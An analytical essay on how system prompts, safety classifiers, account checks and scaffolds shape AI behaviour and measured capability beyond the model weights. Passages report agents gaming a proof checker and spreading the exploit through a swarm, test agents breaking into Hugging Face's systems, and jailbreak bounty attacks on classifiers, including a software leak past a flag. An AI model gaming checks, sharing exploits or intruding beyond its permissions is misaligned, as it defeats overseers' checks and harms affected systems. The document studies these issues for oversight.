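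Their analysis comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate skill from caution. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses, and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower $c$ means the model refuses more readily, whether or not the request is safe.

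Prompts that stressed refusing gave an average $c$ of 0.302, and prompts that stressed answering gave 0.553. The change was in the same direction for all 13 models. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, close to the average, going from the first value to the second lowers refusals from about 82% to 74% of unsafe requests and from about 7% to 4% of safe ones. More explicit prompts also lowered $c$, but $d'$ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 for the three versions). $d'$ varied far more between models than between prompts.

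This result supports examining the weights, because it suggests that a model's ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones comes mainly from training. The evidence is strongest for the ten open-weight models, which each answered 850 requests. The three frontier models answered only 28 to 30 each. Another model classified the replies, and a human checker agreed with only 72 of the 105 classifications checked. The system prompts tested also had one simple aim each, while commercial ones combine many.

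### Three changes to Claude Code

Some product settings change behaviour without adding written instructions. One is reasoning effort, a value such as "medium" or "high" sent with each request. It affects how long the model thinks, how many files an agent reads, how much it checks its work and how much it does before consulting the user. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude almost always thinks before answering at high effort but skips this for simple tasks at low effort. Anthropic tells developers that the default is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and high for most other Claude models. An auditor who keeps the default settings may therefore compare two models at different levels of effort.

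The product also decides how much of the earlier conversation to send with each new message, and the model cannot use anything the product leaves out.

In a postmortem dated April 23, 2026, Anthropic traced a month of complaints to three mistaken changes in Claude Code and two related products, including one to a system prompt. The API was unaffected, so an auditor testing the same models through it would have missed these problems.

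On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on April 7 the company restored high effort. Anthropic had lowered the default deliberately and announced the change in the product, but later decided that it was the wrong trade-off.

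The change of March 26 contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it, so that its reasons for each edit remain available. To save money, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but the program deleted it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working, but it became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing text they had already processed, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

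On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, and added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests while removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The drop was modest, but few people reading that line would have expected it to affect programming at all. Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

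Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline and were hard to tell apart from the usual ones. Some staff used a test version of Claude Code instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the deletion bug, one of them even when engineers tried the public version. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and it passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The original tests missed the effect of the length limit because they did not include the test that it affected. Anthropic has promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, introduce risky changes gradually and have more staff use the public version.

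### Two failures of Grok

Grok is xAI's chatbot, which replies to posts on the social network X. In the early hours of May 14, 2025, it began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball salaries, wrestling or HBO's name changes. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt that required a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to make its reviews stricter, monitor Grok around the clock and publish Grok's prompts. It had given a similar explanation in February, after Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

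The second failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when xAI updated code upstream of Grok. The update added a set of retired instructions to the model's prompt. During the 16 hours that it was live, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the update, not the language model. The company tested the instructions separately and identified three harmful ones, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. They encouraged the bot not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like an engaging human. In threads with extremist posts, Grok copied the extremism.

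Musk emphasized a different problem on July 9, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That points partly to the weights, since a better-trained model might have resisted the same instructions. Both explanations come from xAI's side. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by US Senator John Hickenlooper's office, asked what checks the company had introduced after May and whether tests before the updates had shown any warning signs.

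When people asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it searched online and found the "MechaHitler" meme from the July failure. Willison (2025) reports that xAI corrected this with another addition to the prompt.

An overseer who held only the weights would have learned little about any of these five problems:

| Problem | What tests of the weights alone would have shown | What would have revealed the problem |
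|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower default effort | How the model performs at each level, but not which level users get | The effort value in the product's requests |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Normal performance, if the overseer's own software kept the reasoning | The text sent to the model after an idle hour |
| Claude Code: length limit | Normal programming scores | The right programming test, with and without the new line |
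| Grok, May 2025 | Ordinary answers to questions about baseball | The live prompt, or a few ordinary questions to the bot |
| Grok, July 2025 | At most, that the model would imitate extremists under certain instructions | The full text that the bot's software assembled, or its replies in hostile threads |

### Why the prompt is not enough either

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, warn overseers against relying on reading system prompts. A prompt shows what a developer wants, but its effect varies with the model, the task, the phrasing and the length of the conversation. A regulator who approves the wording may therefore approve the developer's intentions without knowing how the system behaves. A company could also write an exemplary prompt and use further training to make the model behave differently. Neumann and colleagues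 want regulators to test outputs, and to repeat the tests whenever the prompt or its setting changes.

Grok's behavior gives some support to the worry about hidden influences. In tests in April 2025, it no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests further training or output adjustments as possible causes, but nobody outside the company could tell which, if either, was responsible.

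The same three researchers reviewed 287 papers for *Prompt Governance?* (2026) and found contradictory claims about nearly everything system prompts might achieve. Some papers report that prompts improve accuracy, and others find no measurable effect. Some recommend giving the model a role, while one concludes that the effect may be largely random. The review collects claims without testing them, and its papers date from 2022 to 2025, so it partly describes weaker models. Newer models can follow prompts very reliably, as GPT 5.4's 98.3% shows. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results also suggest that the direction of an effect can be predictable even when its size is not. But none of this would have helped a reader foresee the downside of Anthropic's length limit, which only a test revealed.

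Neumann and colleagues still think prompts are useful as records. Keeping dated versions that list the reasons for each change and who approved it would let an investigator connect a change in behaviour to a decision. After the May incident, such a log could have shown who changed Grok's prompt and when, as long as that person could not also bypass the log.

### Confidential review by outsiders

Most developers keep their system prompts secret, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), though some publish them and the EU's code of practice expects evaluators of the riskiest models to receive them. Secrecy protects trade secrets and makes attacks harder, but it also hides instructions that work against users. As a compromise, Lin, Zhu and colleagues proposed in *AISPA* (July 2026) that developers submit their prompts to independent auditors before release. The auditors would keep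 the text confidential, but the public could see which products had earned a certificate.

The auditors would label individual instructions, usually one sentence long, as protective or problematic under eight headings: honesty about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, respect for the user's choices, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness. They would not label instructions that only define what the product does, such as an instruction to store a user's preferences, but they would label a ban on storing sensitive information as protective.

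Lin and colleagues tried the method on 88 commercial products. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed labels, six trained people checked them, and three experts made the final decisions. A "problematic" label needed all three experts to agree. The results include:

- 87 products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 had one under every heading.
- 34 products had at least one problematic instruction. One prompt forbade the model to say that it was an AI. Another required it to ignore certain faulty commands without telling the user.
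- Average prompt length grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 in 2025, and the number of protective instructions more than doubled.

The final dataset has 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones. These counts do not match the 3,249 instructions in the paper's summary, so its totals warrant some caution. The prompts came from public collections of leaked or disclosed texts, and some may be out of date. Prompts for 38 products appeared in only one collection, so there was no second copy to compare them with.

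The ranking of companies is weaker evidence than the examples. Anthropic came first, with an average of 62.3 protective labels per product, but its own model proposed the initial labels, and counting instructions gives long prompts an advantage. A company could raise its score by adding sentences that have no effect on the product's answers, because the method doesn't measure those answers.

A review before release would not have prevented the failures at Anthropic and xAI either. Reviewers would probably have approved Anthropic's length limit as a matter of style. The person who changed Grok's prompt in May had already avoided one review. In July, xAI would presumably have submitted its current instructions, without the retired ones that its code brought back. AISPA is better suited to instructions that a company writes deliberately and keeps in place. Users cannot see these instructions,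 and testers may not find them unless they know what to ask.

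## How much of a system's safety lies outside the weights?

On a few dangerous topics, safeguards outside the weights can determine whether a user gets any help. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, but reported that Fable 5, with its safeguards on, made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks.

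Companies now rely on such additions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### Refusals, filters and account checks

In post-training, the developer teaches the model to refuse certain requests. This tendency is stored in the weights, so every copy has it. The effect can be large. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to extract forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

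Other safeguards run on the company's servers, including the classifiers that block or reroute requests. Account checks control who may use which version, and rate limits cap how much each account can request. The company also monitors for misuse that shows up only across many conversations, and can then close the account.

Some safeguards depend on both the weights and the software around them. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk. The stricter behaviour is in the weights, but the judgement that a user is high risk comes from outside them. An overseer testing the weights would see the stricter behaviour only by reproducing whatever signal the model receives about the account.

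Safeguards can also restrain the model's own actions. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented this. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the break-in depended on how the agents were configured. Better weights also helped in a simulation based on the incident, where GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

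### Choosing a threshold

A safety classifier typically scores each request or answer, and the company chooses the threshold above which the system intervenes. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Let $H$ and $F$ again be the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the system stops. If $\pi$ is the share of all requests that are harmful (the base rate), then the share of stopped requests that really are harmful is

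$$\frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

The table shows one imaginary classifier at three thresholds. Its ability to separate the two kinds of request, $d'$, is 4.3 throughout.

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests stopped | Share of stopped requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 4,000 | 2.3% |
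| High | 84 | 16 | 500 | 14% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium stops 11 more harmful requests, but it also stops about 3,500 more harmless ones, or more than 300 for each harmful one. Even at the high threshold, six out of seven stopped requests are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common.

The result depends heavily on how common misuse is among the people making requests. If 1% of requests were harmful instead of 0.01%, then 71% of the requests stopped at the medium threshold would be harmful. This is one reason to combine classifiers with account checks, which let a company be strict with a group in which misuse is common and lenient with people it has vetted.

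It also matters what happens to a flagged request. If wrongly stopping a harmless request costs $C_F$ and missing a harmful one costs $C_M$, the system should step in whenever the probability of harm exceeds

$$\frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one, a system should step in when the chance that a request is harmful exceeds about 0.1%. If the system instead reroutes flagged requests to a weaker model that could not do the harm, and an answer from that model is only a fifth as annoying as a refusal, the threshold falls to about 0.02%. A company that reroutes requests can therefore flag far more of them than one that refuses them.

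### Anthropic's classifiers

The most detailed public results come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. Both were based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden categories, such as explaining high-school chemistry (permitted) and acquiring restricted chemicals (forbidden). A language model without refusal training wrote examples for each category, and the classifiers learned from these. To cover a new danger, the company can extend the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

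After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. The participants had to find a single approach that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One report seemed to succeed, but the cause was a mistake in the surrounding software, not in the weights of the main model or the classifier. The software let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

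That prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it automatically. With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of attacks of kinds held back from training, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on real Claude traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the service took 23.7% more computing. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the earlier prototype, not the version with the low rate of false refusals.

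The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reduced both drawbacks. It first replaced the separate checks with one classifier that reads each answer together with the request. Attackers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate they would have found about four, so the difference could easily be luck. In a later version they found five in 569,000 queries, compared with about 11 expected at the older rate, so luck is a less likely explanation.

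Reading everything together cost about 50% more than the old design, so the later version used two stages. A small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one that is roughly three times as expensive to run. The small classifier's false alarms matter less because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. If running the large classifier on everything would cost $100, the two stages together cost about $43, with $33 for the small classifier and $10 for the large one.

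The final version uses even less computing because it relies on a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of values the main model already calculates while writing. Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold cut in computing compared with their single classifier. If the older design still added about 24% to the service's computing, the new one would add about 1%. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no single method got answers to all eight test questions in the detail an unguarded model would give. False alarms fell while resistance to attack improved, so Anthropic must have built a better classifier, not merely raised the threshold for flagging.

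The developer ran these tests on its own product and covered one type of danger, and most of the attackers were seeking bounties. Experts outside the bounty programme found general ways to bypass the two-stage version that had no probes, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

A probe is also hard to classify as either part of the model or a separate safeguard. It cannot run without the main model, so under one of Sun and colleagues' rules it arguably belongs to the model. But if the developer stores it in a separate file, an overseer who receives "the weights" may not get it.

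### One model under two names

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists a fourth category, requests about building cutting-edge AI. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

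Besides Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic planned a third arrangement that would give selected biologists the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

Anthropic set the thresholds low to release the model quickly. Most questions about biology or chemistry went to Opus 4.8, even if they were harmless. The overall trigger rate of under 5% of sessions therefore includes both people who never ask about biology and people who mostly ask about it. An Anthropic representative acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the system might block some harmless requests at first.

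Security workers have a similar complaint about restrictive models in general. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco's security research group, that the restrictions hamper teams responding to an attack in progress, while the attackers use AI without such limits. Cisco sells security products, so it is not neutral, but defenders do need to ask many of the questions that attackers ask.

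How well the safeguards resist determined misuse is less certain than how often they activate. Participants in an external bounty programme found no general way past them in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks preventing every such method is probably impossible. It aims to make misuse slow and expensive enough to detect, so it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days.

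Tests of one product can still reveal a lot about the other. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 deceived people or cooperated with misuse, and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That inference is sound for behaviour that doesn't trigger the classifiers, but not for requests about hacking or biology, which another model usually answers.

A company can also withdraw access entirely. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both products because of a US export control directive, so for a while the public could not use them, even though the weights were the same.

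### A hacking test with the safeguards off

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a test that shows how much a safety assessment depends on which system an overseer wants to judge. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many standard security practices and, unlike the institute's earlier networks, has no weakness planted for the model to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help on every completed run.

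In the test covered by *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its record is strong evidence of reliability under these conditions, because 12 straight successes would occur less than 5% of the time if the true success rate were below about 78%. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete an easier network, succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

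The conditions limit what follows from this. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further limits:

- Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding, so the test could not show whether the models would avoid detection.
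- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. That left less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

The test shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can find and carry out a new attack on a hardened network from a favourable starting point, but not that it can break in from the internet or that a customer could make the public product do the same. OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

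A long attack also gives those safeguards many chances to act. The institute's easier network takes 32 steps to complete. If a monitor had a 10% chance of detecting each step, independently of the others, it would have about a 97% chance of detecting at least one. The true figure would be lower, because a monitor that misses one step will tend to miss similar ones.

The same result may underestimate what someone who holds the weights could do. The institute calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". It gave the models no internet access, and they might achieve more with more time or better tools. Neither a thief nor someone who downloads openly released weights would face the company's classifiers, account checks or monitoring. Learned refusals would offer little protection either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, while controls on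 a company's platform can persist. A test of stolen weights that left the refusals in place would therefore underestimate the danger.

"Safeguards disabled" can mean that a classifier was switched off, which leaves the weights unchanged, or that a learned refusal was removed, which requires either different weights or a setting that the model has learned to follow. Thesis9 interprets the phrase as covering both kinds of safeguard, and the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the tested weights may not be exactly those the public now uses. US testing agreements can also supply models with reduced safeguards, and the weights of those models may likewise differ from the public versions.

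An overseer would have to repeat the same network test through an ordinary customer account to find out what the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference between the two results would measure how much the safeguards contribute, as long as both tests used the same weights, tools and time limit.

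## How much do scaffolds, tools and other agents add to what the weights can do?

The same weights can score 30 percentage points higher on a test when their scaffold, the software around them, changes, and in one case they scored 82 points higher. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games for AI agents, in the scaffold the organisers use to compare all companies' models. It scored 100% in a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The adapted scaffold mainly gave the model a better memory of the game so far.

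### One task, step by step

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a payroll program that pays some employees twice. The model and the scaffold take turns:

1. The scaffold gives the model the request and a list of tools. The model writes a plan: reproduce the fault, find the cause, correct it.
2. The model writes a tool call, such as a command to run the program on last month's data. The scaffold checks that the agent has permission and runs the command.
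3. The scaffold adds the result to the text and runs the model again. If the text has become too long, the scaffold cuts or summarises it.
4. The model writes a note that the fault affects only people who changed departments. The scaffold saves the note and includes it in later inputs.
5. The model's first correction fails a test. The scaffold passes on the error message, and the model tries something else.
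6. The scaffold stops when the tests pass, when the model reports that it has finished, or when the time or money runs out.

Tools let the model hand over work that is slow or unreliable to do in text. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, gives an example in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code in a closed-off computing environment. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat rules and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

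Permissions determine what a tool call can do. With read-only access, the payroll agent can suggest a correction. With access to the live system, it can make the correction or mistakenly overpay every employee. Tests of the same weights can therefore give different results if the agent has more access, which is why the setup error in the UK's Zero Energy hacking test matters.

Computing time helps in two ways. The model can think for longer before it acts, which, as Bengio and colleagues report, has produced particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. The scaffold can also let the model try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

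$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time would succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88% of the time. In practice the figure is lower, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. To benefit from the extra attempts, the agent also needs a way to recognise a successful one, such as a reliable test.

### What memory added on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in a game without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to work out the rest by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs on each level compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. An agent that forgets a rule and has to rediscover it therefore loses points, even if it eventually finishes the level.

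In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so poorly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor result to two features of the official scaffold. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

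OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old text instead of deleting it, a method called "compaction". The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. With these changes, the model seemed not very far behind ordinary people at these games, whereas its earlier score had suggested it was far below them.

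ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in two scaffolds. The standard one carried forward only the notes that the model chose to keep. The adapted one preserved the model's reasoning between requests and used compaction. On a set of games that ARC Prize does not publish in full, the results were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold | Gap in points | Cost, standard | Cost, adapted |
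|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Reasoning effort mattered much more in the standard scaffold than in the adapted one, where it made almost no difference. With effort set to "none", the model scored 34 points higher in the adapted scaffold than it did at maximum effort in the standard one, and it cost less to run. Longer thinking seems to have partly made up for poor memory, since a model that has lost its earlier conclusions can work them out again if it has time.

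The model in the bottom row had reasoning switched off, so it presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, and much of its gain probably came from a fuller record of the game. It is less clear why "none" beat "low" in the standard scaffold. With reasoning off, the model may have put more of its thinking into the notes, which that scaffold kept.

The choice of scaffold can reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard scaffold, about 11 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a public table of scores, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table does not label the scaffolds, but these scores evidently come from adapted ones.

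The same table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in the standard scaffold and GPT-6, two months later, at 99.95% in the adapted scaffold. With both models in the standard scaffold, the improvement was about 55 points. That is very large, but the new weights alone do not explain the full 92-point difference between the listed scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for relying on the 99.95% score when it announced an era of artificial general intelligence.

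ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which scaffold to use in tests. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July results by saying that a standard setup without one company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings in its own products because they match real use. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but it is right that the standard scaffold shows little about what a ChatGPT user gets. A shared scaffold is still better for comparing models under equal conditions, as ARC Prize argues. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

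### Capability as a maximum

A third scaffold, Schema, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games to 95.35%. The same weights had scored 13.3% in the standard scaffold. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Schema works. The model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far and revises it when a prediction fails. It then uses the program to plan its moves.

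So GPT-5.6 Sol has at least three scores on the same games, and none of them is "the" capability of the weights. Let $S(m)$ be the set of systems that somebody could build on a model $m$, and let $\phi(s)$ be the average score that a system $s$ would get on a task over many runs. The model's capability on that task is then

$$C(m) = \max_{s \in S(m)} \phi(s)$$

Any system that an overseer tests belongs to $S(m)$, so its true score is a lower bound on $C(m)$. The 13.3% was a correct measurement of one system, but another system built on the same weights might score higher.

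As with configurations in general, this definition is useful only if the overseer limits $S(m)$ to realistic systems. One way is to ask for the highest score a system can reach with a stated budget and stated tools. The overseer also has to decide whether other models count as tools, because a criminal could use a weak model without safeguards to split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, then send the hard parts to a stronger model that would have refused the whole task.

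Testing several scaffolds and reporting the best score tends to overstate performance, because luck helps decide which one wins. Suppose an overseer tries ten scaffolds that would all average 50%, and each measurement has a typical error of five points. The best of the ten will score about 58% on average. The overseer can correct for this by running the winner again on new tasks and reporting only the second score. Zeng and colleagues' result has a mild form of this problem, because they reran Sol at a higher effort on games where it had scored below 80 and kept the better score. They also reported the result without verification by ARC Prize and used games that anyone can study in advance. These weaknesses may have added some points, but they can hardly account for a gain of 82.

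Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, also reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own software, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The company has a product to promote, so the exact figure deserves less weight than a result from ARC Prize.

A model's best known score can rise for years after training ends, as people find better ways to use it. This was already clear with much weaker models. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and cheap extra training. They estimated that most of these improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Some of the methods changed the weights slightly, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of scaffolds, and it is now mainly of historical interest. A better scaffold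 may overturn a finding that a model cannot do something, but not a finding that it can.

### Do better models need less scaffolding?

There is good evidence that newer models need less of some kinds of scaffolding. Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score for a frontier model in the standard scaffold was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in early July. Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.16% later that month. By December it had passed 80%, without a comparable improvement in the scaffold. Extra components can also be useless. ARC Prize (2026) describes a winning entry in one of its contests that performed best with all its additional components switched off.

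Hand-written strategies are probably the first thing that better models can do without, and they transfer badly. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score mostly reflected how well the scaffold's author understood the first game. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, devised its own shorthand for planning moves, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", and wrote its own programs when it had somewhere to run them.

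The gain from memory, by contrast, shows no clear decline as models improve. The adapted scaffold added 37 points for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Faisal's figures of 49.8% and 97.5% give a gap of 48 points. OpenAI's two settings had added only 25 points for the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol, though on a different set of games. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 must close as standard scores approach 100%, because adapted scores cannot exceed 100%, but that would not show that memory had stopped mattering on harder tasks.

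A better model can write a better search program, but it can't run the program without permission or use an observation that the scaffold has deleted. More capable models may depend more on a particular scaffold, because developers train them to work in it. OpenAI trains its models on conversations in which their private reasoning is kept and old material is summarised, so the official scaffold put GPT-5.6 Sol in conditions unlike those of its training. Developers also keep changing their scaffolds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the new model together with an update to the scaffold of Codex, the company's programming agent. Together, the two changes made the agent finish one set of web tasks 1.9 times as fast.

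### How other agents change conduct

Other agents can make a system more capable by dividing up the work and sharing what they find. They can also change how each agent behaves. The technology site tbreak describes a swarm of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. The agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a flaw in the automatic checker. A way to exploit it spread through the swarm's shared library, and the agents got the remaining 34 problems past the checker in 27 minutes.

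About 24% of the agents resisted by auditing fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints. They could not stop the cheating because the scaffold gave them no way to enforce anything. The same weights might have produced a very different outcome if agents could have removed fake proofs from the library.

The trick could spread without any change to the weights because it reached the other agents as text in their input, as a search result would. An overseer who tested the agents one at a time could have missed the problem, since an agent that would never have found the flaw alone could copy the trick from the library.

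Agents' influence on each other is easy to overestimate when the evidence comes from incidents rather than experiments. OpenAI's agents shared exploits on a message board before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and bad behaviour seemed to spread from there. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have attracted agents that were going to misbehave anyway. Distinguishing the two explanations would require an experiment that shows the exploits to some agents and hides them from otherwise identical ones.

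### Testing without the developer's scaffold

An overseer who has the weights can rebuild some of the missing scaffold. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning is fairly simple, and the overseer can also read it. ARC Prize, which tested GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's API, could preserve the reasoning but not read it. Reproducing the exact tool descriptions and summarising method that the developer used in training is harder, and a poor imitation may lower the model's score without any sign that something is wrong.

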